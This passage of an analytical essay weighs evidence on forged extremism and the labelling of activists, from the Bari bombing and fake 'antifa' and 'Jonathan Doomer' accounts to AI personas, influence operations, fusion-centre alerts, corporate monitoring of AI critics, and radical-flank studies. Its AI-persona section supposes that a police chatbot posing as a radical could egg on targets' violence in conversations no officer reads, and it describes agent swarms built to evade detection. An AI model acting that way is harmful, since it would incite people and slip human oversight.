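To get search warrants, investigators said the bomb had been on the floor behind the seat, where the two activists would have seen it. The damage to the car showed that it had been under the seat. The bomb also had a motion trigger, which suggests that someone meant it to go off when the car moved. The activists are unlikely to have knowingly driven around with such a bomb. In July prosecutors declined to file charges.

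The forgeries may have made the accusation easier to believe, but there is no proof that they caused the arrests. Investigators also had genuine statements to draw on, such as Cherney's remark to *60 Minutes* in March that if he had a fatal disease he would strap dynamite to himself and blow up a dam.

Bari and Cherney sued in 1991, and Bari's estate continued the case after she died of cancer in 1997. In June 2002 a federal jury found that three FBI agents and three Oakland police officers had violated the pair's constitutional rights, and awarded $4.4 million. Most of the damages were for violations of their free speech rights under the First Amendment, and the rest were for the unlawful arrests and searches. The defendants later settled for $4 million.

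The jury was not asked to decide who planted the bomb. A few days after the explosion, someone signing as "The Lord's Avenger" wrote to the Santa Rosa *Press Democrat* and claimed responsibility for that bomb and another at the Cloverdale mill. The writer described both devices in accurate detail, and so had probably built them or knew who had. The letter gave religious reasons for the attack, which may have been sincere or may have been another forgery, meant to send investigators after the wrong suspect. Different people have since accused the timber industry, the FBI and people in Bari's private life. Prosecutors have never charged anyone.

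| Claim | Level |
|---|---|
| FBI agents and Oakland police violated Bari's and Cherney's rights | 2: jury verdict |
| Opponents forged the press releases | 4: the text contradicted the public renunciation, and the organisers denied writing it |
| A timber company wrote or commissioned them | 5 |
| Any named person or organisation planted the bomb | 5 |

The jury's findings were serious, but they concerned how officials treated two bombing victims after the explosion. The verdict does not prove that the FBI tried to kill Bari, though some supporters treat it as proof.

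### The false "antifa" account

After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020, protests spread across the United States, with looting and arson in several cities. On 31 May the Twitter account @ANTIFA_US told its "comrades" that this was the night to move into white residential areas and take what was theirs.

Twitter suspended the account the next day, saying that it was linked to the white nationalist group Identity Evropa and had broken rules against fake accounts and inciting violence. The account was only days old and had a few hundred followers. But Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, had already shared a screenshot of the post with his 2.8 million Instagram followers, and Twitter could not remove it from Instagram.

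Twitter's finding falls between levels three and four on the scale. The company had login data that outsiders could not see, so its conclusion is stronger than one based on the account's style or timing. But it did not publish the data, so others could not check the conclusion.

Over the next few days, armed residents took to the streets of small towns in the American West in response to rumours that busloads of antifa activists were on their way. In Forks, Washington, people followed a multiracial family who had stopped for camping supplies in a converted school bus, and someone then felled trees across the road to trap them at their campsite. The rumours had many sources, and nobody has shown that this account started the one in Forks, but it added one more apparent confirmation to a story people were already spreading.

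### "Jonathan Doomer"

In spring 2026, the X account @JonathanDoomer posed as a radical opponent of AI. "Doomer" is a mocking word for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. The journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project investigated the account together and connected it to Build American AI.

Obsolete quotes their description of the posts. About two weeks before the attack on Sam Altman's home, the account answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the phrase "we don't call 911". In other posts the operator compared Altman to a caterpillar that wears the body parts of insects it has killed, called supporters of AI "organic drone[s]", and predicted an AI apocalypse within a year. The operator also boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage their data centres' cooling.

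The investigators tied the same group to a second account, "Doomers are dumb", which attacked AI safety advocates from the opposing side. Anyone who controls two such accounts can post extreme statements from one and ridicule them from the other, though these two may not have been used that way.

The evidence comes in several pieces, and they support different conclusions.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
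|---|---|---|
| Build American AI's statement that these were "parody meme accounts run by an outside vendor" | The group's own contractor ran the accounts | The vendor's name, its instructions, and who at the group had seen the posts |
| Leading the Future's associates shared the network's content | People around the super PAC knew of at least some of the accounts | Whether they knew who ran them, and whether they ever shared the violent posts |
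| Memelord Technologies sells the kind of material the accounts posted | The company could have done the work | Whether it did |
| People linked to the super PAC blamed similar language for the attack on Altman | Someone on that side could gain from violent posts in the movement's name | Whether anyone wrote the posts for that purpose |

The first item is much stronger than the others. When the investigation appeared, one of the investigators called the evidence circumstantial, which was fair at the time. Within days, in early June, Build American AI made its admission, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported. The admission moved the claim that a vendor for the group ran the accounts from level four to level one. The quoted words refer to the accounts together and do not single out "Jonathan Doomer", but Transformer understood them to include it.

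The evidence level for the link to Memelord did not change with it, because Build American AI did not name its vendor. Memelord is a paid service for making memes, run by the entrepreneur Jason Levin. In August 2025, Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York posted a cartoon that Levin had made, according to Hell Gate's *Why Did Andrew Cuomo's Campaign Post Content from a Memelord*. But many other firms and freelancers also make memes for campaigns, so Memelord's role in the accounts remains at level four at best.

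It is also easy to read too much into who shared the posts. The Tech Oversight Project reported in its newsletter *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* that Leading the Future's affiliates were almost the only people who amplified the network. It named Josh Vlasto, who co-leads the super PAC, and Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive. Counting Kwon as an affiliate assumes a connection that OpenAI denies. Much of the network's content was jokes at the expense of AI's critics, including memes that used pictures of people with Down syndrome. Sharing those memes may reflect badly on someone, but it is not evidence that they knew about a fake activist with a rifle.

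Build American AI defended the accounts as parody. Some of the posts fit that description, since few readers would take the caterpillar or the dryer lint for a serious programme. The rifle post is harder to explain as a joke. Since April 2025, X has required parody accounts to start their names with a word such as "parody" or "fake", but "John Doomer", the name Obsolete gives, has no such word. A reader who saw only the rifle post had little reason to suspect satire.

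A few days before the admission, OpenAI had said it had no "visibility into" Leading the Future's operations. A spokeswoman later told Transformer that neither OpenAI nor Greg and Anna Brockman had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it. Leading the Future's spokesman said that Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffat, alone make all decisions about candidates, policy and operations. The spokesman was denying that OpenAI gives the orders, but his answer also narrows down who was responsible for supervising the vendor.

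The Tech Oversight Project claimed in its headline that Leading the Future paid for the accounts, that they were a false flag, and that they called for violence. The first claim is close to what Build American AI admitted, although the money may have come through the nonprofit. The second concerns motive, which nobody has admitted or documented. As for the third, the rifle post implied a threat, but none of the known posts includes an instruction to attack anyone. The newsletter's summary also described the super PAC as "funded by OpenAI and Palantir", while the item itself attributed the funding to executives from those companies.

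A careful claim would be that a contractor for an industry-funded group ran an account that posed as a violent AI safety supporter, and that the group calls the account a parody. Calling it fabricated extremism requires showing that the operator meant people to mistake it for the real movement. The missing parody label and the rifle post suggest this intent, so this claim reaches level four. The claims that Leading the Future's leaders or OpenAI ordered the posts are both at level five.

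There is also no evidence that Altman's attacker saw the account. The rifle post came before the attack, so its author was not exploiting it. Still, the timing could lead the other side of the argument to wrongly dismiss a real attack as a hoax because someone else had been posting fake threats.

### AI-generated personas

A person could have written all the known posts by "Jonathan Doomer" within an hour. AI matters more when someone wants to run many characters at once or have them hold long private conversations.

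Massive Blue, a New York company, sells American police a product called Overwatch, which uses AI personas to talk to suspects by text message and on social media. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* shows from public records that departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for it. Its intended targets included suspected drug and human traffickers, "college protesters" and "radicalized" political activists. Overwatch had led to no known arrests by summer 2024.

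Software makes it harder for supervisors to tell when informing becomes inciting. A human officer has to decide to urge someone on, but a language model that police have set up to sound like a radical might go along with a target's violent talk because it is playing that role, and do so in hundreds of conversations that no officer reads as they happen. But the software can keep a complete transcript, and defence lawyers who obtained it could see exactly who first suggested what.

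Operators can also fake a movement's supporters in large numbers. In the months before the 2026 midterm elections, hundreds of social media accounts appeared with videos of AI-generated young people praising Donald Trump. The Star's *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026) describes three videos in which a blonde, a brunette and a redhead, each at a different sports venue, spoke the same line. The videos also shared a caption, down to a missing space after a comma. The New York Times counted at least 304 such accounts on TikTok, and other researchers found about twenty more elsewhere, according to Media Confidential (2026). Some had more than 35,000 followers, and none carried an AI label. Researchers could not tell whether a commercial content farm, a foreign government or someone running an experiment was behind them.

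These accounts flattered the movement they imitated, but others have tried to divide one. In June 2025 the Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies online manipulation, reported that Russians and Iranians were posing as Trump supporters to split American conservatives over the war between Israel and Iran. Legal Insurrection, a conservative blog, welcomed the finding in *Russia, Iran Using Social Media Bots to ‘Destabilize MAGA from Within’* (2025). Many genuine Trump supporters also opposed American involvement in the war, so the finding is convenient for the other side of that argument, but it does not show that people who agree with the fake accounts are fake themselves.

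OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company banned for covert propaganda. One group, which OpenAI nicknamed "Data Center Bandwagon", wrote posts in English about data centres raising Americans' electricity bills, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026). OpenAI was in the best position to detect the accounts because they used its product, but it also needs data centres and benefits if their opponents look foreign. The posts repeated a complaint that many residents had already made on their own and didn't call for violence, but exposing them could still make real objectors look like impostors.

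Most networks researchers have caught so far were not very persuasive. *Digital Yard Signs*, a study from Clemson University, examined automated accounts that posted about the 2024 presidential race and at least five Senate races. The accounts attracted few likes or reposts. Their operator relied on replying to real users' posts, which guaranteed some views with little effort. DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024) found a network that used replies more selectively. Its accounts posed as concerned citizens and addressed politicians directly, including Joe Biden, Ted Cruz and Lindsey Graham. Even if thousands of a network's posts are ignored, its claims can still reach a wide audience if one politician believes a fake citizen and repeats them.

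Some researchers expect the next networks to be much harder to spot. In *Science* in January 2026, Daniel Schroeder and colleagues described "swarms" of AI agents that keep stable identities and memories, pursue a common goal, and adjust their writing to how people respond. A swarm could evade the usual search for identical, simultaneous posts by wording one idea in thousands of ways and posting at different hours. Its agents could also discuss sport or cooking for months before turning to politics. A forger could use a swarm to invent a whole extremist faction, with internal arguments and a history. The article is a forecast of what the technology allows, and the identical captions on the pro-Trump videos show that some operators in 2026 were still using much less sophisticated methods.

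Investigators already fail to trace some fake accounts to their operators, and better concealment would make this harder. *PromptPasta* (2025), a report by the security company Alethea, describes a network that used generative AI to promote Trump and later to criticise his administration. X suspended at least 70 of the accounts during the investigation, but Alethea could not link them to anyone in particular. A large number of posts can help investigators, as when Model Republic traced the fake accounts that had defended Nvidia in thousands of posts. But a forger who only wants to discredit a movement doesn't need that many. The "antifa" account had a few hundred followers and needed only one famous person to share a screenshot.

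## Labelling lawful critics as extremists or foreign agents

Extremist labelling can rest entirely on real events, so it is harder to disprove than a forgery, which loses its force once someone proves who wrote it. An official or company groups protests, boycotts and complaints with a few real crimes under a broad category, such as "extreme activities". Every entry may be accurate, but people then repeat the category's name without saying what it includes, so someone who held up a banner gets the same label as someone who started a fire. Police circulate a bulletin about extremists, newspapers quote the bulletin, and legislators cite the coverage as a reason for a new law.

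### "Outside agitators"

In the civil rights era, Southern officials blamed protests on "outside agitators", usually meaning northern radicals or communists. The phrase implied that local black residents had no serious complaint of their own. In an open letter in April 1963, eight white clergymen in Birmingham, Alabama, made the charge more politely, calling the city's demonstrations "unwise and untimely" and saying that outsiders were partly leading them.

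Martin Luther King replied from the city's jail. He was an outsider in the sense that he lived in Atlanta, but he answered that the local affiliate of his organisation had invited him, and that nobody who lives in the United States is an outsider anywhere in the country. He also warned that if white people dismissed nonviolent organisers as agitators, millions of black people would turn to black nationalist groups.

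The charge that protesters were outsiders was true of some participants, but it gave a false explanation of why the rest took part. George Wallace, Alabama's segregationist governor, made the charge again during the Selma marches of 1965. Supporters had traveled to Selma from all over the country, but black residents had been trying to register to vote there for years before the supporters came.

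The claim that protesters are outsiders can sometimes be checked. During the protests that followed George Floyd's murder in 2020, Minnesota's governor, Tim Walz, said that most of the people on the streets of Minneapolis were not from the city. Jail records suggested otherwise. They cover only the people police caught, but they were better evidence than the governor's estimate.

### Animal rights activists and the FBI

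*Revealed* (Carlile, 2025) draws on more than 400 pages of leaked documents from the Animal Agriculture Alliance, an American meat and dairy industry coalition. The alliance kept a database of over 2,400 people, some of whom had only "affiliated" with an animal rights group on social media. Its definition of "extreme activities" included hanging banners and observing conditions on farms, as well as arson and harassment. In its minutes, staff also counted roadside memorials to animals killed in lorry accidents.

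In 2020 Matt Johnson, a member of the protest group Direct Action Everywhere, went home to Iowa for his birthday. The alliance tracked him through his social media posts and reported his movements to the state's pork producers' association. It also sent the association his girlfriend's name and a photograph, so that people could look out for her too. The association replied that the local sheriff knew.

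The alliance also had undercover operators inside Direct Action Everywhere, who sent it daily reports, photographs and audio recordings. They were therefore informants, though Carlile does not describe them urging anyone to break the law. The alliance used some of the files to discredit people privately. When former senators Bob Dole and Bob Kerrey became advisers to the Humane Society in 2015, the alliance gave activist profiles to a former member of Dole's staff "to use in personal conversations".

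Alliance staff briefed fusion centres, offices that states set up after the September 2001 attacks to share intelligence with federal agencies. They also briefed a Department of Homeland Security council on critical infrastructure that FBI staff attended, and officials received a weekly newsletter that named individual activists. After Direct Action Everywhere published a map of farm addresses, the alliance told its members that it would raise the matter with its FBI contacts. Carlile cites earlier reporting that the alliance had lobbied the FBI to consider animal rights activists a bioterrorism threat.

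Someone who walks from one barn to another can carry an animal disease, but calling that person a bioterrorist implies that they mean to spread it.

The label also entered the law. The alliance's predecessor had campaigned for a 1992 federal law against what it called animal rights violence, and industry groups later pressed for activists to face terrorism charges. In 2006 Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act, which allows sentences of up to twenty years for property damage even if nobody is hurt. Activists had burned down laboratories and other buildings, and in 2005 a senior FBI official called animal rights and environmental extremists the leading domestic terrorism threat. The act expressly protects peaceful picketing and other lawful expression.

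Prosecutors have seldom used it. Will Potter, a journalist who has written a book on the subject, told Carlile that it frightened people anyway, and that "countless people" had asked whether a protest would get them called terrorists. He believes this fear reduced civil disobedience, but he offered no figures to separate its effect from other causes.

The alliance "categorically rejects" Carlile's account of its work. Its spokeswoman said it shares relevant information with the food industry and does not try to direct law enforcement, but did not answer questions about surveillance. The FBI said it can never open an investigation based solely on activity protected by the First Amendment. Trade associations have no equivalent rule about whom they may watch or what information they may share.

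The leaked documents put the database and the briefings at level three of the five-level scale. Little is known about what the alliance's staff told police at those briefings.

### "Anti-tech violent extremism"

In May 2026 *WIRED* reported on more than 1,000 pages of police and federal documents about "anti-tech violent extremism". A New York counterterrorism office said that upheaval from AI over the next five years might fuel large protests that "devolve into civil unrest" and extremist violence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’*. A fusion centre in Western Pennsylvania named foreign states, criminals and environmental extremists among those who might target data centres.

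The documents covered very different kinds of conduct. The New York office drew attention to the prosecution of Ziz LaSota, who allegedly led a group with radical beliefs about AI and links to several murders. Gizmodo noted that several fusion centres were tracking town halls and budget committee meetings that residents attended.

A separate leak, described in The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026), shows how analysts connected the two kinds of conduct. In December 2025, the fusion centre inside the Philadelphia Police Department sent other agencies an alert about data centres. The centre's analysts wrote that violent extremists were "likely interested" in attacking data centres, but admitted they had no specific information about plans to do so in the area.

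The analysts relied mainly on internet posts. One anarchist blog had called for a "Butlerian Jihad", the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and ended with "ATTACK! ATTACK! ATTACK!" but named no target. A Facebook meme was a joke about a moral duty to sabotage data centres, and the analysts said commenters had discussed a proposed Amazon site as a "potential target". They also cited a federal report on an image board where users talked about magnets, explosives and an electromagnetic pulse weapon.

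The alert then listed four possible signs of a growing threat:

- more "disruptive First Amendment activity" against data centres
- small acts of vandalism
- online calls to boycott or protest against local data centres
- "extensive criticism of higher utility bills" caused by them

Only vandalism is a crime in itself.

Police have a security case. Someone had tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home by the time these documents became public, and people who plan violence sometimes discuss it online first. Police need to know about large protests to send enough officers. A comment that picks out a particular building as a target deserves a closer look, even if it turns out to be a joke. A police spokesman, Sergeant Eric Gripp, said that such assessments provide "situational awareness" and do not treat lawful activity as criminal. The four signs describe the threat level across a region and do not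 accuse any particular person. If public anger rises, the number of people prepared to act on it might rise too.

But a sign helps identify dangerous people only if it is much more common among them than among everyone else. A Gallup poll found that seven in ten Americans oppose having a data centre near their home. Suppose that a region has four million adults, ten of whom are planning an attack, and that all ten have complained about their electricity bills, as have half of the other residents. A complaint then raises the chance that someone is an attacker from 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 200,000, and police would have about two million people to consider. Asking about the shifts of a particular site's guards would be a far better clue, because hardly anyone else does that.

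Fusion centres have made this mistake before, issuing warnings about Black Lives Matter protesters and opponents of oil pipelines. In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor, Ed Rendell, apologised because the state's homeland security office had paid a private firm for alarming reports on groups that included opponents of fracking. Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, told *WIRED* that reports of suspicious activity let officers "see what they want to see in the facts".

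The documents are good evidence of what analysts told other officers to watch for, but much weaker evidence of what those officers did. None of this establishes that police investigated anyone for complaining about a bill, and The Intercept names no such person.

### Anthropic's monitoring of activism

Companies with staff to protect make similar lists. In September 2026 the reporter Daniel Boguslaw wrote in *The American Prospect* that Anthropic was building "an extensive monitoring system" to watch people who campaign against fast AI development. He drew on job advertisements, a podcast interview with the company's security managers, and earlier press reports.

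In August, Anthropic advertised for an analyst to "identify, assess, track, and investigate" global threats, including terrorism, crime and activism. Its advertisement for an *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security* also lists activism among the threats, and mentions a separate team that assesses individuals and groups who may pose a risk to the company's people.

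In the podcast, recorded in 2025, a security manager named Keon Ellison described an Anthropic executive's trip to a large city. Protest organisers had brought a demonstration forward because of a problem with their permit. Samdesk, a company that sells real-time alerts, gave Anthropic about an hour's warning, and the security team took the executive to the hotel by another route and through a service entrance. A colleague said the goal was "proactive and predictive and preventative" management of threats. Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach.

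Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw, but its advertisements say the team's purpose is to protect the company's people, facilities and operations. In July it had told *The Wall Street Journal* that it follows "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to catch escalation early. The *Journal* reported that Anthropic had already been tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company took to the police.

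At least some of the reported behaviour was alarming. One man told Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a semi-automatic rifle and had the chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". He later told *The San Francisco Standard* that he had been joking. Anthropic told the police about him but refused to show them the messages, citing its policy, so the police could not check the accusation themselves.

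The evidence supports a narrower claim than Boguslaw's. Anthropic's own advertisements establish, at level one, that its security staff treat activism as a category of threat. But Tech Times UK's *Anthropic To Track Anti-AI Activists Before Crime Using 'Predictive' Surveillance* (2026) points out that nothing in the podcast suggests the company investigated anyone at the protest or reported them to police. There is no sign that it used Claude to monitor the protesters, and steering an executive around a crowd does not harm the people in it. There is also no known equivalent of the meat industry's files on activists' partners or its briefings to police about lawful campaigners.

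The person-of-interest process is more worrying because outsiders do not know what puts someone on the list. Few people would object to listing those who threaten staff, but if the criterion is "activism", lawful critics could end up in the same files as people who buy rifles and talk about killing the chief executive. The wording of the advertisements is consistent with either criterion.

Boguslaw also warns about proposals to declare AI "critical infrastructure", the legal status that water and electricity supplies have. He argues that AI companies would then get more government intelligence and have more influence over whom agencies regard as a threat. The meat industry's briefings to the infrastructure council show that this can happen, but not that AI companies would use their access in the same way.

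### Subpoenas and hidden backers

Critics of AI companies have also been accused of being fronts for someone else. In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk, one of its founders, who wanted to stop it from restructuring as a for-profit company. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and The Midas Project.

Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, made his subpoena public that October. He said a sheriff's deputy delivered it to his home while he and his wife were having dinner. OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode had supported. Tyler Johnston said OpenAI asked The Midas Project for a list of everyone it had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices.

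OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that Encode had filed a court brief supporting Musk's case, and that this raised fair questions about who was funding Encode. Companies routinely use subpoenas to find out whether an opponent in court is working with others. Calvin and Johnston denied that Musk funded their groups.

Kwon's explanation justifies asking about Musk's money much better than it justifies asking for messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". OpenAI has acknowledged the subpoenas, which puts their existence at level one. Calvin's claim that the company meant to intimidate its critics is at level four, because it rests on how much OpenAI asked for and how little of it concerned Musk. A small nonprofit has to pay for legal advice whether or not a subpoena turns anything up.

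The same month, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, attacked Anthropic over its co-founder Jack Clark's essay on the dangers of AI. Sacks wrote that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy", 404 Media reported. Regulatory capture means a company bends the rules in its own favour.

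Anthropic has a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI, and it later gave millions to a group that campaigns for regulation, so Sacks was entitled to raise the question. But his remark also made independent safety groups and state legislators look as if they were acting for the company. SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, fits poorly with his theory that the company was using regulation to crush start-ups, because the law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Several nonprofit leaders insisted on anonymity when they discussed the subpoenas and Sacks's comments with TechCrunch, because they feared retaliation.

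Sacks and OpenAI questioned these groups' motives but did not call them violent. The charge is difficult to answer because someone with a selfish motive can still give an accurate warning.

### Foreign accounts and local opposition

In spring 2026 hundreds of people protested in Box Elder County, Utah, against the approval of the Stratos Project, a planned 40,000-acre data centre. They said officials had pushed it through without properly consulting the public. Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian television personality and the project's lead investor, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers were "proxies for the Chinese government". He later said he had "no evidence" for this and now faces a defamation lawsuit, according to Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*.

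In June, OpenAI published a report on China-linked accounts that had used ChatGPT to write posts against American data centres. The operators wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, and posed as Americans from various backgrounds. OpenAI thought they probably worked for a private technology company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. In one case they asked ChatGPT for comic strips about the rising price of electricity capacity, based on a real article in a regional newspaper. Accounts on X then posted the comics with links to genuine news stories.

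Most of the posts received little or no visible response, and OpenAI put the operation in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. It concluded that the operators had tried to exploit concerns Americans already had. The report contains nothing about the organisers in Utah, so it does not support O'Leary's claim.

In a wider study of the first half of 2026, Alethea, the security company behind *PromptPasta*, found that Russian, Chinese and Iranian media and social media accounts were promoting stories against American data centres. The *New York Times* based an article on the study in July. Richards accepts that the posts are real and finds some of the activity worrying, such as fake pages that seem to come from Bangladesh. But he points out that most of the examples were reposts or translations of American journalism, including a PBS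 film with thermal images of data centres and a Reuters report on household bills. Many were for readers outside the United States.

Alethea warned that such activity could lead to "stalled permits, radicalized opposition" and abandoned projects if nobody stopped it. When Richards asked about the posts' effects, the company answered that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact". Alethea had counted and described foreign posts, but it had not established how many Americans saw them, whether they changed anyone's mind, or whether anyone went to a protest because of them, so its data could not test its prediction about permits.

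| Claim | Main evidence | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The Utah organisers worked for China | O'Leary's word, which he withdrew | 5 |
| A network from China posed as Americans to criticise data centres | OpenAI's account records, only partly public | Between 3 and 4 |
| Its operators worked for Chinese provincial governments | OpenAI's assessment of their prompts and work reports | 4 |
| Foreign posts caused local opposition | None; OpenAI saw almost no engagement and Alethea did not measure effects | 5 |

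Foreign operators choose subjects that people are already angry about, because those are the easiest to exploit. They are therefore likely to be active in any large domestic dispute, whether or not they influence it. To show that a foreign government was behind local opposition, an investigator would need evidence that it had paid or instructed the organisers, or that residents had joined because of its posts.

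Evidence of foreign involvement does sometimes exist. In May 2016, Russian operators used two Facebook groups, one hostile to Islam and one supposedly for Muslims, to call rival rallies outside the same Islamic centre in Houston. Real people came to both, and Facebook's records later tied the groups to Russia. Even in this case, where the operators had arranged the time and place, the Texans who came held their own opinions about Islam.

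## What these methods do to public support and to movements

John Breen expected the public to turn against the Lawrence strikers when it heard about the dynamite, and opponents who fabricate extremism today count on the same reaction. Social scientists have studied how extreme protest affects public support, but mostly by using real protests or ones the researchers invented, rather than acts that a movement's opponents faked.

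### Experiments on extreme protest

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, ran six experiments with a total of 3,399 participants, according to Psyciencia. Participants learned about a movement whose activists used either moderate tactics or extreme ones, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. Tactics counted as extreme if people saw them as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both. The movements ranged from animal rights to opposition to abortion. In every experiment, participants supported the movement less when its activists were more extreme, mainly because they no longer identified with the activists. In five of the six, they also supported the movement's central cause less.

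James Ozden, a protest researcher, objects in *Feinberg et al., 2020* that these experiments make everyone read about the protest. In real life, a peaceful march may get no coverage, while an extreme act reaches millions. Attention can help a cause that few people have heard of, but if each viewer comes away less sympathetic, a larger audience increases the total loss of sympathy.

A movement's extreme wing may raise or lower support for its moderate wing, which is called the radical flank effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this effect with 1,116 American participants who read about two animal rights groups. The first group used either moderate or radical tactics, depending on the version. In the radical version, its activists blocked traffic, doused meat trucks with blood and entrails, and in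 some cases advocated violence against farmers. The second group was peaceful, and all participants read the same description of it.

Radical tactics cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99 on a seven-point scale. They raised support for the peaceful group from 5.01 to 5.25, a gain about a quarter the size of that loss. In a second experiment, 1,656 people read about climate groups. Support for the peaceful group rose from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100 when activists in the other group damaged property and threw stones and bottles at the cars of fossil fuel employees. In both experiments the peaceful group's gain was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation.

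Simpson and colleagues explain the gain as a contrast effect, in which the peaceful group looks more reasonable beside the radical one. Radical tactics produced the gain much more reliably than radical goals did, and it did not depend on participants' political party. Support for the movements' wider aims on animal rights and climate did not change. But participants read about the two groups one after the other, which makes contrast more likely, and the descriptions kept the groups clearly separate.

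Later experiments also found that radical protests mainly reduce support for the activists who take part. Nylund and colleagues showed 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain descriptions of either a climate rally with placards or a blockade with spray paint. Readers supported the blockaders less, but the researchers found no evidence of lower support for the wider climate movement or for climate action, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025).

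Dasch, Bellm and colleagues got less consistent results in *The Radical Flank*. They wrote fake newspaper articles about protests that were entirely nonviolent, violent, or nonviolent with a radical flank. In one experiment, 485 people in Britain read about a dispute over university catering, and the radical flank raised support for the moderates. In a second, 455 people read about an American campaign against fracking, and the radical flank lowered support for the radicals instead. People who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics.

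### Riots, elections and a blocked motorway

Experiments can isolate a cause, but they measure opinions minutes after participants have read a description. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Wasow examined how black-led protests affected American presidential elections from 1964 to 1972. He counted a county as exposed to a protest if it took place within 100 miles in the two years before the vote. Exposure to nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the vote by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. In heavily white counties, exposure to protests in which protesters used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

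Because riots might have broken out in places already moving towards the Republicans, Wasow looked at the week after Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968, when rain kept some people off the streets. Rainfall that week is unlikely to have changed votes in November except by preventing riots, so it works almost like assigning riots to places at random. He estimated that violent protests lowered the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points in counties that were at least 90 percent white. Rain earlier or later that month had no clear effect on the vote, as one would expect if the riots were responsible.

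A direct comparison of counties gave a smaller loss of 1.6 to 1.8 points. Wasow then simulated the election 10,000 times without the 137 violent protests that followed the assassination, assuming that each had cost the Democrats about two points nearby. Hubert Humphrey, the Democratic candidate, won about 75 percent of the simulations but lost the actual election to Richard Nixon, who had campaigned on "law and order".

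The political scientist Ryan Enos warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying these results directly to the present, because racial tension during the period studied was near its peak for the century and the riots were far more destructive than recent ones. Enos and two colleagues had also found a contrary case, cited by Wasow, in which some voters became more liberal on local education measures after a riot in Los Angeles.

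A riot can also damage a movement that did not organise it. Interviewers were surveying people in Barcelona in May 2016 when the eviction of squatters set off street violence. *If a Fight Starts, Watch the Crowd* (Muñoz and Anduiza, 2019) compares people interviewed before the violence began with people interviewed after. Support for 15-M, a broad Spanish protest movement against austerity, was 12 points lower in the second group. Most of the fall was among people outside the movement's core supporters.

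In some real cases, radicals also seem to have helped moderates. The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect", studied donations to seven civil rights organisations in the 1950s and 1960s. He found that moderate groups received more money as other groups became more radical (Waging Nonviolence, 2022). Donors may have given to strengthen the moderates against the radicals, rather than because they liked the moderates more.

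In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking London's M25 motorway. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people before and after. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate*, a write-up of the surveys, reports that support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have warmed to Friends of the Earth. But the whole country had heard about the blockade, so there was no unexposed group for comparison, and a United Nations climate conference began the same week. The surveys also showed signs of polarisation over climate policy.

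Social Change Lab, the British research group behind this work, had already commissioned three YouGov surveys of about 2,000 people each around an earlier wave of protests. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* reports that support for climate policies did not fall. The group has a possible conflict of interest because its recent funders, listed in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, include the Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for disruptive protest.

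### Why the findings seem to conflict

The studies measured support for different things.

| Study | Tactics | Support for whom, and how it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | Blockades, vandalism | Movement: fell. Its cause: fell in five of six experiments |
| Simpson and colleagues | Vandalism, threats, stone-throwing | Radical group: fell. Peaceful group: rose slightly. Cause: no change |
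| Nylund and colleagues | Blockade, spray paint | Activists: fell. Wider movement and cause: no fall found |
| Wasow | Riots | Democratic Party: fell |
| Muñoz and Anduiza | Street violence | A movement that had not organised it: fell |
| Ostarek and colleagues (2024) | Motorway blockade | Moderate group: rose slightly. Cause: signs of polarisation |

Someone stuck on the M25 could disapprove of the blockade, dislike Just Stop Oil and still want less oil drilling. A poll on any one of these opinions would reveal little about the other two. Voters in 1968 could not express such opinions separately, because the only way to vote against the rioters was to vote against the party they connected with civil rights.

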